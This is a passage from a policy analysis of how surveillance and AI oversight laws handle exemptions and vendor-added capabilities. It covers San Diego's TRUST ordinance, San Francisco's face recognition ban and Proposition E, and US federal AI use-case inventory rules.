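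Gloria asked the council to abolish the deadline for existing tools. Privacy groups proposed three more years instead, and in July 2023 the council unanimously moved the deadline to 9 September 2026, extending the grace period from one year to four. Government Technology reports that in the same vote the council excluded databases and software for internal administration, such as programs for managing job applicants.

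### The seventeen exemptions

Late in 2023 the city compiled a new inventory of more than 300 technologies, which still included Google Maps. The mayor's office then proposed a longer exemption list, and the council approved it 6–2 on 23 January 2024. The amended ordinance has seventeen exemptions. The first twelve revise older entries, and the last five, (M) to (Q), are new.

| Item | What it exempts | Limit in the text |
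|---|---|---|
| A | Office equipment, business applications, search engines | No ban on surveillance use since 2024 |
| B | Parking ticket devices | Solely for parking enforcement |
| C | Handheld cameras and recorders | Manual operation; no design for secret use |
| D | Devices such as night vision goggles | No recording, transmission or remote access |
| E | Radios and email systems | Mainly for internal communication |
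| F | Software for records, payroll and residents' requests | Listed purposes |
| G | Medical equipment | Information used solely for medical purposes |
| H | Police interview room cameras | None |
| I | Case and records management systems | None |
| J | Phones and tablets | No modification beyond "stock manufacturer capabilities" |
| K | Tools for investigating and evaluating city staff | Conduct of staff, contractors and volunteers |
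| L | Systems for collecting revenue | No sharing except to collect money owed |
| M | Access control and fixed security cameras | Used to safeguard city property |
| N | Emergency dispatch, booking and criminal history systems | None |
| O | Other public agencies' databases | Listed purposes, including law enforcement |
| P | Detectors for hazardous materials | Designed for that task |
| Q | Police software for analysing approved or exempt technology | None |

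The council also widened the exemption in entry (A). The 2022 text exempted office equipment only if it "will not be used for any public surveillance" or law enforcement functions related to the public. The 2024 text drops that condition and adds search engines and "City operational business applications", a term it does not define. An office program that gains an AI assistant therefore probably stays exempt even if staff use it to profile a resident. Under the 2022 text, that use could have ended the exemption.

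Entry (O) exempts some databases by name, including Offender Watch and ARJIS. Seattle's reviewer placed Offender Watch, a sex offender database, outside that city's surveillance law by deciding that its main purpose was not surveillance. Naming the database gives San Diego's staff a clearer answer. ARJIS is a network through which dozens of law enforcement agencies share arrest records, photographs and notes of field interviews. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reports that privacy advocates objected to this entry. KPBS had earlier reported that US Customs and Border Protection had access to ARJIS.

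The exemption for phones and tablets, (J), covers city devices and those employees own and regularly use for city business. It avoids the problem San Francisco had when its face recognition ban turned out to cover staff iPhones. But a device is exempt only if it doesn't go beyond its stock capabilities, so the exemption depends on who adds a feature. A phone loses the exemption if a city technician installs a face-matching tool, but keeps it if the manufacturer adds the same tool in a system update. Apps are less of a problem because the city can classify them separately. For example, the San Diego Police Department's *Technology* page includes a "Covert Cloud-Based Mobile Application" in its list of covered tools.

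The definition lists video cameras that staff can access remotely as an example of surveillance technology, but entry (M) now exempts fixed cameras that the city uses to safeguard its buildings, reservoirs or "other physical assets". Seattle exempts such cameras only if they are there "solely" for security. San Diego uses "solely" to limit its entries on parking devices and medical equipment, but not in (M), so a camera that protects a library and also helps the police follow a suspect could remain exempt.

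Exclusions like these were common before San Diego had a law. In April 2021 Rebecca Williams reviewed sixteen local surveillance laws in the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*. Many excluded medical equipment, devices for issuing parking tickets, and cameras attached to government property. She warned that a city could use the camera exclusion to keep powerful streetlight cameras out of review, and the medical exclusion to do the same for face recognition kiosks. Only four of the sixteen applied to every department without exceptions for some police technologies or investigations. San Diego exempted medical and parking equipment from the start and exempted building cameras in 2024, which moved its law closer to the ones she criticised.

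Williams suggested pairing a definition based on principles with separate lists that officials can update as policy documents. San Diego wrote its exemptions into the municipal code, so the council must pass an ordinance to correct them. Marni von Wilpert, the chair of the council's public safety committee, seemed to expect this when she promised to bring the law back for amendment "as often as we need".

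### The argument over analysis software

The mayor's office argued that the 2022 definition was too broad and obstructed ordinary work. Madison said the amendments would "give city staff clear direction" and let the city keep using the systems it needs. The inventory supports her argument on entries such as (A) and (F), since a public hearing on Google Maps would protect nobody. It gives weaker support for exempting security cameras or police databases, because these hold information about people's movements and arrests. A better argument for exempting the databases is that San Diego does not control most of them, and the council could cut city police off from state criminal records by refusing approval.

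Raul Campillo, a council member, added entry (Q) during the meeting; it was not part of the mayor's proposal. It exempts any software that the police use to analyse approved or exempt surveillance technology and its data. The council president, Sean Elo-Rivera, objected that he found software that "supercharges the technology that has been approved" to be "super concerning". He accepted that the law needed some "common sense" changes but voted against the package. EFF, a digital rights group, later called the council's decision a "stunning reversal".

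The likely rationale for (Q) is that the council has already considered a camera's risks, so a second review would be redundant. But those risks depend heavily on how its recordings are analyzed, since software can search a year of them for one person. The rationale also fails for exempt tools, because the council never reviewed the collection of their data.

Read literally, (Q) exempts even facial recognition software that the police run on footage from approved cameras, although the definition lists facial recognition as surveillance technology. The use policy for those cameras might still forbid it. Software like the program Seattle's police tried on body-camera audio would probably be exempt too, since San Diego treats body cameras as covered technology but exempts the analysis of their recordings.

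### A building camera learns to search

Suppose a fixed security camera records the entrance to a San Diego library. In March 2027 the vendor adds a search function that lets staff type "red jacket, grey backpack" to find every matching person in the recordings.

The camera fits the general definition because it records images of identifiable people and staff can access it remotely. But it is exempt under (M) as a fixed security camera that safeguards a city building, and the new search function does not change that. If staff began using the search mainly to trace people who posed no threat to the library, a critic could argue that the camera no longer served to safeguard it. To support that argument, someone would first have to find out how staff use the camera.

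The city could instead treat the search function as separate software. It analyses images of people, so it also fits the definition. If the police run the search, (Q) exempts it as software for analysing an exempt technology. Library staff would have a less secure exemption for the same search. (Q) covers only the police, so the staff would have to argue that the search is part of a security system under (M).

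Each year by 1 February, the ordinance requires departments to report on their approved surveillance technology and list the software updates, hardware upgrades and configuration changes that "expanded or reduced" its capabilities. The 2024 amendment improved this rule, because the older wording covered changes in system access, data retention or data access, and a search function might alter none of them. But the ordinance states that exempt devices are not surveillance technology, so the library does not have to report updates to them.

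The result is different for a streetlight camera that has an approved use policy. The police would have to list the same update by 1 February 2028, eleven months after it arrived. They would also need the council's approval before using the camera in a way the policy does not describe. (Q) creates a conflict here, because the police could say that they are only running exempt software on approved footage. The ordinance does not specify which rule prevails.

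### The police test the exemption

In December 2025 the police signed a contract for Flock Nova, a platform from the plate reader company Flock Safety, without notifying the council or the privacy board. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed the contract in April 2026 after a public records request. Nova can combine data from plate readers, video, emergency calls and police records in one search. The contract also gave the police access to "open source intelligence" and to other agencies' data. The pilot was free for a year, after which Nova would cost $230,000 annually.

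Kristopher McAndrew, the police lieutenant who oversees such reviews, said Nova was exempt because it analyses data from approved surveillance technology. He also said the pilot would not have included plate reader data. Exemption (Q) could still apply to emergency calls and police records, which come from exempt systems. It is harder to apply to open source intelligence, which may come from sources the city has neither approved nor exempted. The police said they had not activated Nova and no longer planned to.

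The privacy board had no chance to review the contract. "If something is exempt it never gets to us," its chair, Tim Blood, told Axios. Seattle at least publishes its exemption rulings each quarter. It is also unclear who decides what is exempt in San Diego. In Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026), Blood said the city attorney's office tells the police how to interpret the ordinance, while the office said it only gives advice and does not make the final decision. Blood did not dispute the ruling on Nova, but he wanted board members to take part in close cases. He also thought adding data from a covered technology to the platform would expand that technology and require approval. Council member Henry Foster III called the use of the exemption "inappropriate".

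The contract became public about four months after the police signed it, and only because a journalist requested it. In July 2026 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board was still asking the city attorney to explain how the city identifies surveillance technology, according to its *Minutes of Meeting* (2026).

### Vendor updates and the September 2026 deadline

For covered tools, the board has tried to make departments watch their vendors. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), issued in March, tells departments to report changes even if they did not request them. A department that does not know what a vendor has changed must ask the vendor. The board wrote that departments might have left maintenance to vendors in the past without closely monitoring changes, and that this is "no longer acceptable practice". Its examples of changes include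 a camera with better zoom and a program that starts to process data about more kinds of people.

Departments may find this hard to do. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) found that nobody in the city appeared to be reviewing Flock's security audits, one of which had left out privacy. It noted that the city had no paid professional privacy staff and advised the council to suspend the plate readers until the police had fixed these and other problems. In December 2025 the council instead let the police keep using all 54 of their approved technologies, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025).

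Other departments had barely begun by July 2026, two months before the deadline, and 24 technologies in about eleven of them still needed review. Adding the 54 police tools brings the total to 78, roughly a quarter of the late-2023 inventory. The exemptions probably account for most of the drop, though the city may also have stopped using some tools.

The original law would have required departments to stop using any unapproved tool on 9 September 2026. The 2024 amendment made that date the start of the review instead, so the 24 tools could stay in use. From then on, departments must submit at least one tool a month, and they must stop using a tool only if the council takes it up and fails to authorise it within four meetings. At one a month, the last of the 24 would reach the board about two years after the first.

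The ordinance requires the board to rank existing tools by their potential effect on civil rights. In July the board chose to work department by department, starting with the city attorney's office and the homelessness department. The City of San Diego lists a community meeting for the homelessness department on 4 November, eight weeks after the deadline. These meetings come before the board's review, so the homelessness department, second in line, was still at an early stage.

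At the next annual review of covered police tools, on 16 November 2026, the council withdrew its authorisation for Flock by 7–0 and for the smart streetlights by 5–2, although the cameras remained in place, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The streetlights had prompted the law and were one of the first two technologies approved under it three years earlier. The vote may also narrow exemption (Q). The police can no longer rely on the council's approval of the plate readers to exempt software that analyses Flock's plate data, so they would need another exemption to run it without review.

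## San Francisco: a face recognition ban that covered phones

Like Seattle and San Diego, San Francisco reviews surveillance tools before departments use them, but in May 2019 its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, also voted 8–1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. San Francisco was the first US city to do so, according to Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019). The wording also made it illegal for the city to own recent iPhones, and the board rewrote it that December. In 2024 the city's voters removed police cameras and drones from the same chapter of the city's code.

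### Why the ban covered phones

The ban is in Chapter 19B of the administrative code, which the San Francisco Board of Supervisors created in *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019). Most of the chapter works like San Diego's later law, with a broad definition of surveillance technology, a list of exemptions and a use policy that the board must approve. The ban is a separate clause that makes it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information obtained from it.

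The ordinance defines face recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that "assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by their face. Police identify someone when they compare a stranger's photograph with a set of mugshots. Apple's Face ID only verifies that the person holding an iPhone is its owner. That meets the definition, although unlocking a phone has little to do with the "continuous government monitoring" that the board gave as a reason for the ban.

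Switching Face ID off did not solve the problem, because "obtain" and "retain" apply to possession, and a phone with the feature disabled still contains it. Lee Hepner, a supervisor's aide, said the phones were illegal even with Face ID off, according to a Wired article quoted in Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019). One could still argue that disabled software is not a "process".

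The drafters exempted phones from the law's definition of surveillance technology if nobody had modified them beyond their "stock manufacturer capabilities", a condition San Diego later copied. But the exemption did not apply to the face recognition ban, which has its own defined term and applies "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter".

City employees discovered the mistake soon after the vote, when they began listing the technology their departments owned. The new law required this inventory by the end of August 2019. Without it, the city might have kept breaking its own ban for years, because few people think of a work phone as a face recognition system.

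### What the December amendment allowed

The board passed Ordinance 286-19 unanimously on 17 December 2019, five months after the ban took effect. In *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), it kept the ban but let departments possess a product with face recognition if they meet four conditions:

- The face recognition is a stock feature that the manufacturer installed, and the city needs the product's other functions for essential work.
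- The department did not acquire the product for its face recognition.
- The department cannot delete the feature.
- The department does not use it.

Before buying a new product with face recognition, a department must record in writing that it does not want the product for that feature. The purchaser must also find that the feature comes as standard, that the city needs the product's other functions, and that the product is not available without face recognition. If the product is itself surveillance technology, the department also needs an approved use policy. Every department that possesses face recognition must certify each year that it complies, and publish the certificate.

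The amendment still forbids using face recognition, so, read literally, it lets an employee carry a city iPhone but requires them to unlock it with a passcode. Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) points out that Face ID works only on the device itself, while the ban is aimed mainly at surveillance. The board could have allowed Face ID and still banned surveillance by dropping "verifying" from the definition. It left a harmless use illegal, perhaps because it thought an exception for any use was riskier than some inconvenience.

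Brookline, Massachusetts, avoided the problem by exempting personal devices in its original ban. EFF reports that the town passed the ban on 11 December, six days before San Francisco's amendment. That exemption, like San Diego's for phones, could also cover a phone that later gains a tool for identifying strangers. San Francisco's conditions would still forbid staff to use that tool and require them to delete it if they could.

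The amendment also narrowed the ban in a way that had little to do with phone ownership. The May text covered "any" face recognition technology and any information from it, while the December text covers only face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". The May text would have prohibited San Francisco officers from requesting or using a name that another police force got by running a photograph through its own system, but the December text, read literally, does not prohibit either.

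### Possessing a capability and using it

San Francisco's police had their own face recognition system when the board was considering the ban. In January 2019 they began a 90-day test of software that searched mugshots by face. They disabled access when the trial ended, but Engadget reports that they dismantled the servers only when the ban took effect. The ban covered possession, so the police had to remove the equipment. A ban on use alone would have let them keep it as long as they stopped searching, and they could have restarted the searches later without buying anything.

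The difference between banning possession and banning use matters more when an update adds the capability. In Boston, a newer version of the video analysis program BriefCam added face surveillance, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. A possession ban, like any capability test, applies to the upgraded product immediately, and an auditor can find the violation in the product's specifications. To enforce a ban on use, the auditor would need reliable records of what officers searched for.

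A possession ban covers more ordinary products as manufacturers build the banned capability into them, so it eventually needs an exemption. San Francisco's exemption turned most of its possession ban into a ban on use. If a vendor adds face recognition to a city camera, the department must delete the feature if it can. Otherwise it may keep the camera without using the feature, provided that a feature added by an update counts as "stock". The city requires written findings only before a purchase, not after an update. The first check is the next annual certificate, which the department writes itself up to a year later.

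*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), the San Francisco Controller's Office's audit of Chapter 19B, found that no single body monitors whether departments comply. Departments investigate complaints against themselves, and the board and the public may never hear of complaints that departments do not report. The Committee on Information Technology (COIT), which administers the law, had assigned one full-time employee to it. Since the 2019 amendment, a resident can sue over a violation only if the city fails to correct it within 30 days of a written notice.

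The district attorney and the sheriff are county officers, and state law protects their investigations from interference by cities. They can exempt a technology from the entire chapter by certifying that the ordinance would obstruct their work. The auditors counted 26 exempt technologies at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's, and they name face recognition software as an example for both.

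### Proposition E

In March 2024 San Francisco's voters approved Proposition E, which changed Chapter 19B for the police. Previously, the police couldn't use a new surveillance technology until the board had approved a policy for it. Now they can use it for a year before submitting a policy to the board, and can keep using it after that unless the board passes an ordinance disapproving the policy.

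Proposition E also exempted public safety cameras and police drones from the chapter. The code defines public safety cameras as recording systems that the city installs openly at fixed locations to film streets, sidewalks or the common areas of public housing. The police chief can now authorise these cameras without anyone else's approval. A draft order by the San Francisco Police Department, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), quotes the measure's instruction that police use drones "to the maximum extent possible", subject to the city's policies on privacy and civil liberties.

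Because the face recognition ban is part of Chapter 19B, taking drones out of the chapter may also have taken them out of the ban. The Controller's Office reads the law this way and states that police drones in vehicle pursuits may use face recognition. Under that reading, an officer may use a drone to identify a fleeing driver by face, although a clerk still may not unlock a city phone with Face ID. However, the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, the same word that overrode the exemption for phones in 2019, so it might override the drone exemption too. Proposition E also added exemptions to other chapters of the code, though, and "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter" does not clearly override those.

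The exemption for cameras raises a similar question because its wording doesn't depend on what the cameras can do. Officials also disagree about what the exemptions cover. The auditors list body-worn cameras as exempt, but COIT's inventories list a draft policy for the police department's body-worn cameras as awaiting the board's approval.

### New features on cameras and drones

After the vote, the city announced a pilot of three mobile police cameras with AI, loudspeakers and floodlights, according to the news summary *San Francisco Deploys Mobile Security Cameras*. The city can move these cameras, so they don't clearly fit an exemption for cameras at "fixed locations".

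A larger change came in software when, between September 2025 and March 2026, the police began to test a product that COIT's *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2026) calls "Video Analytics with AI". COIT treats it as a separate surveillance technology, not as part of an exempt camera, so the police will have to submit a policy for it. Proposition E gives them a year from the start of the pilot, so the policy need not reach the board until some time between September 2026 and March 2027. In San Diego, exemption (Q) would probably have excused the same software from review.

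Private camera networks may bring in similar capabilities. eWeek's *Orchestra's Searchable AI Camera Network Expands in San Francisco Without Clear Oversight* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the startup Orchestra had installed more than 100 cameras in the city, with footage people can search using AI, and planned to add 900 more within six months. Orchestra built the network before any city agency became a customer. Chapter 19B requires a policy when a department arranges to regularly receive data from someone else's surveillance technology, but the one-year rule would apply here too for the police.

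The clearest change in San Francisco's use of police drones is how often they fly. Morris (2026), in *SF drone surveillance*, an article that campaigns against the city's drone policy, cites city data showing 1,391 police flights in January and February 2026, up 673% from the same months of 2025. The police department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Proposed Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* describes a DJI model that automatically detects objects in its flight path, a function that helps with flying and does not identify anyone. Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025) lists San Francisco among the cities whose police fly AI-powered drones.

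The board still reviews police drones, but under a California law on police equipment, not Chapter 19B. The police must have a policy for the equipment and report on its use every year. In *Letter Opposing DGO 10.12*, the city's public defender and 14 other organisations argue that the police went beyond the approved policy. They count about 1,122 deployments in 2025, including patrols and general surveillance, which the policy did not list. In mid-2026 the board nevertheless approved the report disclosing these deployments and authorised "continued use of the equipment as described" in it. The police could argue that this approved the patrols after the fact. Under Chapter 19B, a department other than the police would have needed approval before using a tool for a new purpose.

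Privacy groups then turned to the Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department. In September, Lipton and Hussain (2026) wrote in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that drone use had outpaced the department's written policy and evaded local and state oversight. The commission delayed a new drone order so the police could respond to such objections, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026). On 14 October it advanced an amended version 5–1. *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reports that the order, which still needed the board's approval, would ban "general surveillance" and require a warrant before officers use a drone specifically to look inside a home.

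These are limits on use, so enforcing them depends on good flight records. Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, found that the existing records have vague entries and missing data.

### Tools still waiting for a policy

COIT has published an inventory every six months since March 2025. The first two, the *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (March 2025) and its September 2025 successor, can be compared with the March 2026 inventory. The last two columns count technologies for which COIT's privacy board has not yet reviewed a draft policy, excluding the police pilot.

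| Inventory | Approved policies | Technologies they cover | No reviewed draft | Of these, police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 57 | 92 | 43 | 31 |
| September 2025 | 58 | 93 | 35 | 24 |
| March 2026 | 58 | 93 | 37 | 26 |

The police backlog seems to have shrunk in 2025, mostly because some tools are no longer listed. Of the 31 police tools listed in March, only the body-worn cameras and a phone used in hostage negotiations had moved forward by September. Seven others, including the mobile cameras and the alert software Dataminr, were missing from the September list, and the police gained no approved policy in those months. COIT may have renamed or merged some entries, or the police may have stopped using the tools.

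Only three of the 58 approved policies belong to the police. They cover gunshot detection, licence plate readers and access to other people's cameras, and the board approved the latest in September 2022. The 26 police tools that still had no approved policy in March 2026 include four biometric systems, one of which manages photographs, and software that extracts data from phones. COIT states that all 26 were in use before July 2019. The law lets departments keep such tools until the board approves or rejects a policy, so the police lose nothing by waiting. Secure Justice, an advocacy group, complained about the missing policies in June 2023 and sued the city in July 2024.

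The auditors recommended that San Francisco match each review to the technology's risk, as San Jose does. There, the privacy office can approve low-risk uses, and only high-risk ones go to the city council. The Board of Supervisors rejected the recommendation in its response to the audit. The board said COIT already took a risk-based approach in practice, and that treating every technology as risky promoted consistency across departments. Under the current rules, the public library needed the board's approval for devices that count visitors, while the police could start using AI to analyse video without that approval.

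## US federal AI inventories: AI inside common commercial products

US federal agencies have a lighter duty than the city departments in the last three cases. Each agency must publish a yearly list of its current and planned AI "use cases", but no legislature has to approve each tool. A use case is a particular task for which an agency uses AI, so one product can appear on the list several times. President Trump created the duty in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020).

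The order does not apply to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and agencies can leave classified or sensitive uses out of their inventories. It also excludes "AI embedded within common commercial products, such as word processors or map navigation systems", much as San Diego exempts everyday office tools from review. Agencies must still obey privacy and civil rights law when they use these products, so the exclusion mainly affected what the public could see.

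The examples soon became a poor guide. In 2020 the AI in a word processor mostly corrected grammar and suggested the next few words. By 2024 the AI in the same kind of product could draft a whole memo from a one-line request.

Congress put the inventory duty into law in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022. It copied the exclusion for common commercial products only into the definition of an "artificial intelligence system". The inventory section instead covers "artificial intelligence use cases", and the Act's definition of artificial intelligence has no commercial exclusion. Read literally, the Act does not treat a word processor with AI features as an AI system, but using those features to draft letters is still a use case to report. The federal Chief Information Officers Council, which wrote the early inventory instructions, nevertheless told agencies in 2023 to leave such AI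 out.

### Plate readers and voice spoofing

The first prominent objection came from policing experts on the law enforcement subcommittee of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president. The subcommittee began work in August 2023, and contributors to its recommendation included an assistant police chief from Miami, an ACLU lawyer and an executive from the data company Palantir. According to FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory* (2024), they were surprised that the Justice Department's 2023 inventory omitted face recognition and licence plate readers. FedScoop reports that agencies often left out plate readers and voice spoofing, which imitates a person's voice, because of the exclusion for commercial products.

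An agency could use the exclusion's wording to defend these omissions. Private companies buy plate readers too, so an official could call them common and commercial, although they are little like a word processor. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the 'Common Commercial Products'* (2024) points out that the exclusion had no definition beyond its two examples. The subcommittee found no other federal law that seemed to use the phrase. Purchasing regulations define "commercial products" and "commercially available off-the-shelf" items, but neither term matches the exclusion's phrase exactly.

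The subcommittee saw little reason for agencies to disclose ordinary uses of Microsoft Office or an iPhone. Its chair, the law professor Jane Bambauer, told FedScoop that inventories should leave out very basic uses such as autocomplete, because they do not affect anyone's rights. Listing them would also take staff time and make the important entries harder to find, as newsletter software did in San Diego's review queue.

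But police can also use ordinary software for serious purposes, such as building a predictive model in Microsoft Excel, the subcommittee's example. The subcommittee recommended that the exclusion no longer apply when law enforcement uses AI in ways that affect rights or safety. "We don't care if it's a common commercial product," said Farhang Heydari, a member of the subcommittee. Coverage would then depend on how the tool is used.

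This would have turned the exclusion into a conditional exemption. Excel would stay off the inventory while an office used it for budgets, but would have to be added once someone used it to forecast crime. The agency would first have to find out about the forecasting, and the analyst who built the model might not think of a spreadsheet as AI.

The commercial exclusion was probably not the only reason for the gaps. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the Sensitive Law Enforcement* (2024) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 agencies but judged that the Justice Department had complied. The department had told GAO that it considered the missing programs "sensitive", a separate ground for exclusion. Narrowing the commercial exclusion might therefore have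 added nothing to the department's list. The NAIAC subcommittee wanted agencies to get clearance from their chief AI officer before using the sensitivity exclusion.

### From two examples to a test

In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). This memo, known as M-24-10, has no exclusion for commercial products. Its rules apply to the AI functions of a system, not to the whole system, so a drafting assistant would count even if the rest of the word processor did not. The memo presumes that some uses affect people's rights, including tracking vehicles with licence plate readers and copying a person's voice without express consent. OMB had published a draft in November 2023, before the subcommittee's vote, so the recommendation was at most one influence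 on the memo.

M-24-10 also required agencies to reassess AI that affects rights or safety at least once a year and after any "significant modification". Such modifications include software updates that change the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, and major changes in what people use the AI for. Like Seattle's upgrade rule, this requirement covers only tools that officials have already placed in a covered category. Agencies would notice changes in other tools mainly through the next annual inventory.

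The instructions for the 2024 inventory nearly brought the exclusion back. FedScoop's *White House releases final guidance for 2024 AI use case inventories* (2024) reports that a draft left out off-the-shelf or free AI that nobody had modified for government use and that staff used for "routine productivity tasks". Agencies would still have had to report the subcommittee's examples, since neither tracking cars nor forecasting crime is a routine productivity task. The draft would have been harder to apply to an official who uses a chatbot to write letters refusing benefits.

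The final version avoided that problem by dropping the exclusion, which was more than the subcommittee had asked for. Agencies could no longer omit a tool because it was on general sale. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required them to include AI embedded in other products and "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure. They also had to report whether each use relied solely on off-the-shelf or free products.

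The exclusion survived in the rules for buying AI. OMB told officials in its 2024 purchasing memo to ask whether a product is widely available to the public and whether it has "substantial non-AI purposes", according to the law firm Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024). *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued as memorandum M-25-22, kept both questions. A product that a vendor has specialised or customised for an agency does not qualify as widely available.

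This test would probably cover a plate reader, because recognising plates is its main function. Excel would remain exempt even if the police bought it to forecast crime, unless they used it primarily for its AI functions. Going by Vought's own example, word processing software would probably be covered if staff use it primarily for its AI, but would probably be exempt if its AI only suggests text or corrects spelling. An office program can gain a powerful assistant and still have substantial non-AI purposes, so an agency that looked only at the product would keep exempting it. The memo applies to new contracts and renewals, so an agency might not consider a feature added mid-contract until renewal.

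| Document | AI in commercial products | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2020 | Excluded | Similarity to a word processor or map program |
| Draft inventory instructions for 2024 | Excluded on three conditions | Availability, modification and use |
| Final inventory instructions for 2024 | Included | No separate test |
| Purchasing memo M-25-22, 2025 | Excluded if common | Availability, customisation and the role of AI in the product |
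| Inventory instructions for 2025 | Included, but agencies may group everyday uses | Use, and effect on rights or safety |

### M-25-21 and the list of everyday uses

The Trump administration issued M-25-21, its memo on how agencies use AI, on the same day in April 2025 as the purchasing memo. OMB kept the annual inventory, which still covers "AI use cases", and quoted the 2022 Act's commercial exclusion, again only as part of the definition of an "AI system".

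The memo replaced the separate rights and safety categories with a single category, "high-impact" AI. It presumes that tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for a law enforcement decision, but it no longer names plate readers. The new wording could cover software that follows a car by its colour and dents. However, it is narrower in one respect, because the 2024 presumption also covered AI that "significantly influence[d]" an outcome. An agency could now argue that an officer who checks each match is relying on the check, so the plate reader is not a principal basis for the decision. Voice copying is no longer on the list, although a particular use could still meet the general definition.

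OMB gave the detailed instructions in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). It wrote that listing every use of off-the-shelf AI separately had become "impracticable", but that the law did not allow agencies to omit these uses entirely. It listed twenty everyday uses that an agency may report collectively, once for the whole agency. They include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code, planning routes and unlocking a phone by face, which San Francisco still forbids on city phones.

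This is also a list, but of tasks instead of products, and agencies must still report any high-impact use individually. An immigration officer who uses an office assistant to summarise a long policy report is doing a listed task. If the officer has the same assistant assess the risk posed by a visa applicant, and relies mainly on the result, the agency must report that use individually. Other entries need more care, such as transcribing a virtual "interview", which could mean a chat with a job candidate or questioning that decides whether someone can stay in the country.

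OMB's list has no entry for general assistants. A program like Microsoft 365 Copilot instead falls under several entries, including drafting, summarising and "AI-assisted tools in word processors", and a new function not on the list would need its own entry. Agencies have published these everyday uses separately from their main inventories. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) has a separate file for them. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) has "individual" and "consolidated" lists for 2025 but only an individual list for 2024.

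Suppose twelve offices in an agency use the same word processor's AI feature to write first drafts. Under the 2023 instructions, the agency could have reported nothing. In 2024, it might have listed up to twelve uses, depending on how it divided them. In 2025, it could report one collective use, outside the main list. The number of uses on the main list could thus go from zero to twelve and back to zero while the staff's work stayed the same.

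### Did the wording raise the count?

OMB released the combined 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 individual uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop reports that the updated 2024 list has 2,133 uses, which makes the increase 69%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives the same increase and adds that the 2025 total was five times the 2023 total. Government Executive gives a larger increase, 105%, because it uses an early 2024 count of 1,757 that left out late submissions.

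| Inventory | AI in commercial products | Individual uses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Excluded | About 720, from Brookings' ratio | |
| 2024 | Included | 2,133 | Roughly tripled |
| 2025 | Everyday uses may go on a separate list | 3,611 | Up 69% |

The larger proportional jump came in the year OMB dropped the exclusion, as one would expect if the wording mattered, but OMB also changed other rules that year. It told agencies to include doubtful cases, justify withholding sensitive ones, and keep retired uses on the list. GAO had also recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories, so the 2023 total was probably too low even under the old rules. Meanwhile, agencies were adopting chatbots and other generative AI. At 11 agencies that GAO examined in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), reported uses of all kinds of AI rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110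 in 2024.

The 2025 increase is harder to attribute to broader wording, because the option to group everyday uses should have lowered the count. More use of AI and fuller reporting are better explanations. But the total overstates how much AI is in operation, because it includes uses that are still in development and some that agencies have retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses.

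The Justice Department's entries point to both causes. The department's *AI Inventory* describes the 2024 list as a significant expansion on 2023 and cites M-24-10 and the August instructions as the source of the requirements. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the department listed 315 uses for 2025, 31% more than in 2024, and that 188 of them were active. Law enforcement accounted for 62% of the deployed uses, and the FBI's uses doubled. The department said it had withheld some information because of legal restrictions on sharing it.

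The FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial product that analyses images and video, does not fit the explanation that disclosure depends on the wording of the instructions. The Justice Department added it to its 2023 inventory in early 2024, while the commercial exclusion still applied. It was then missing from the 2024 inventory, although the new instructions were broader. If the FBI had stopped using Rekognition, the department should have kept the entry and marked it as retired. The department may have withheld the entry, renamed it or decided that it no longer met the criteria.

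To estimate how many uses were added by ending the exclusion, an analyst could count those that agencies marked as solely off-the-shelf on the 2024 form and remove any that had appeared in 2023. The result would be a rough upper limit, since some of those tools would be new purchases. But Brookings notes that some agencies' entries lack the identifiers needed to follow a use from year to year. The 2025 form also drops the off-the-shelf question, so agencies report only whether they bought the system from a vendor, had it built under contract or developed it in-house.

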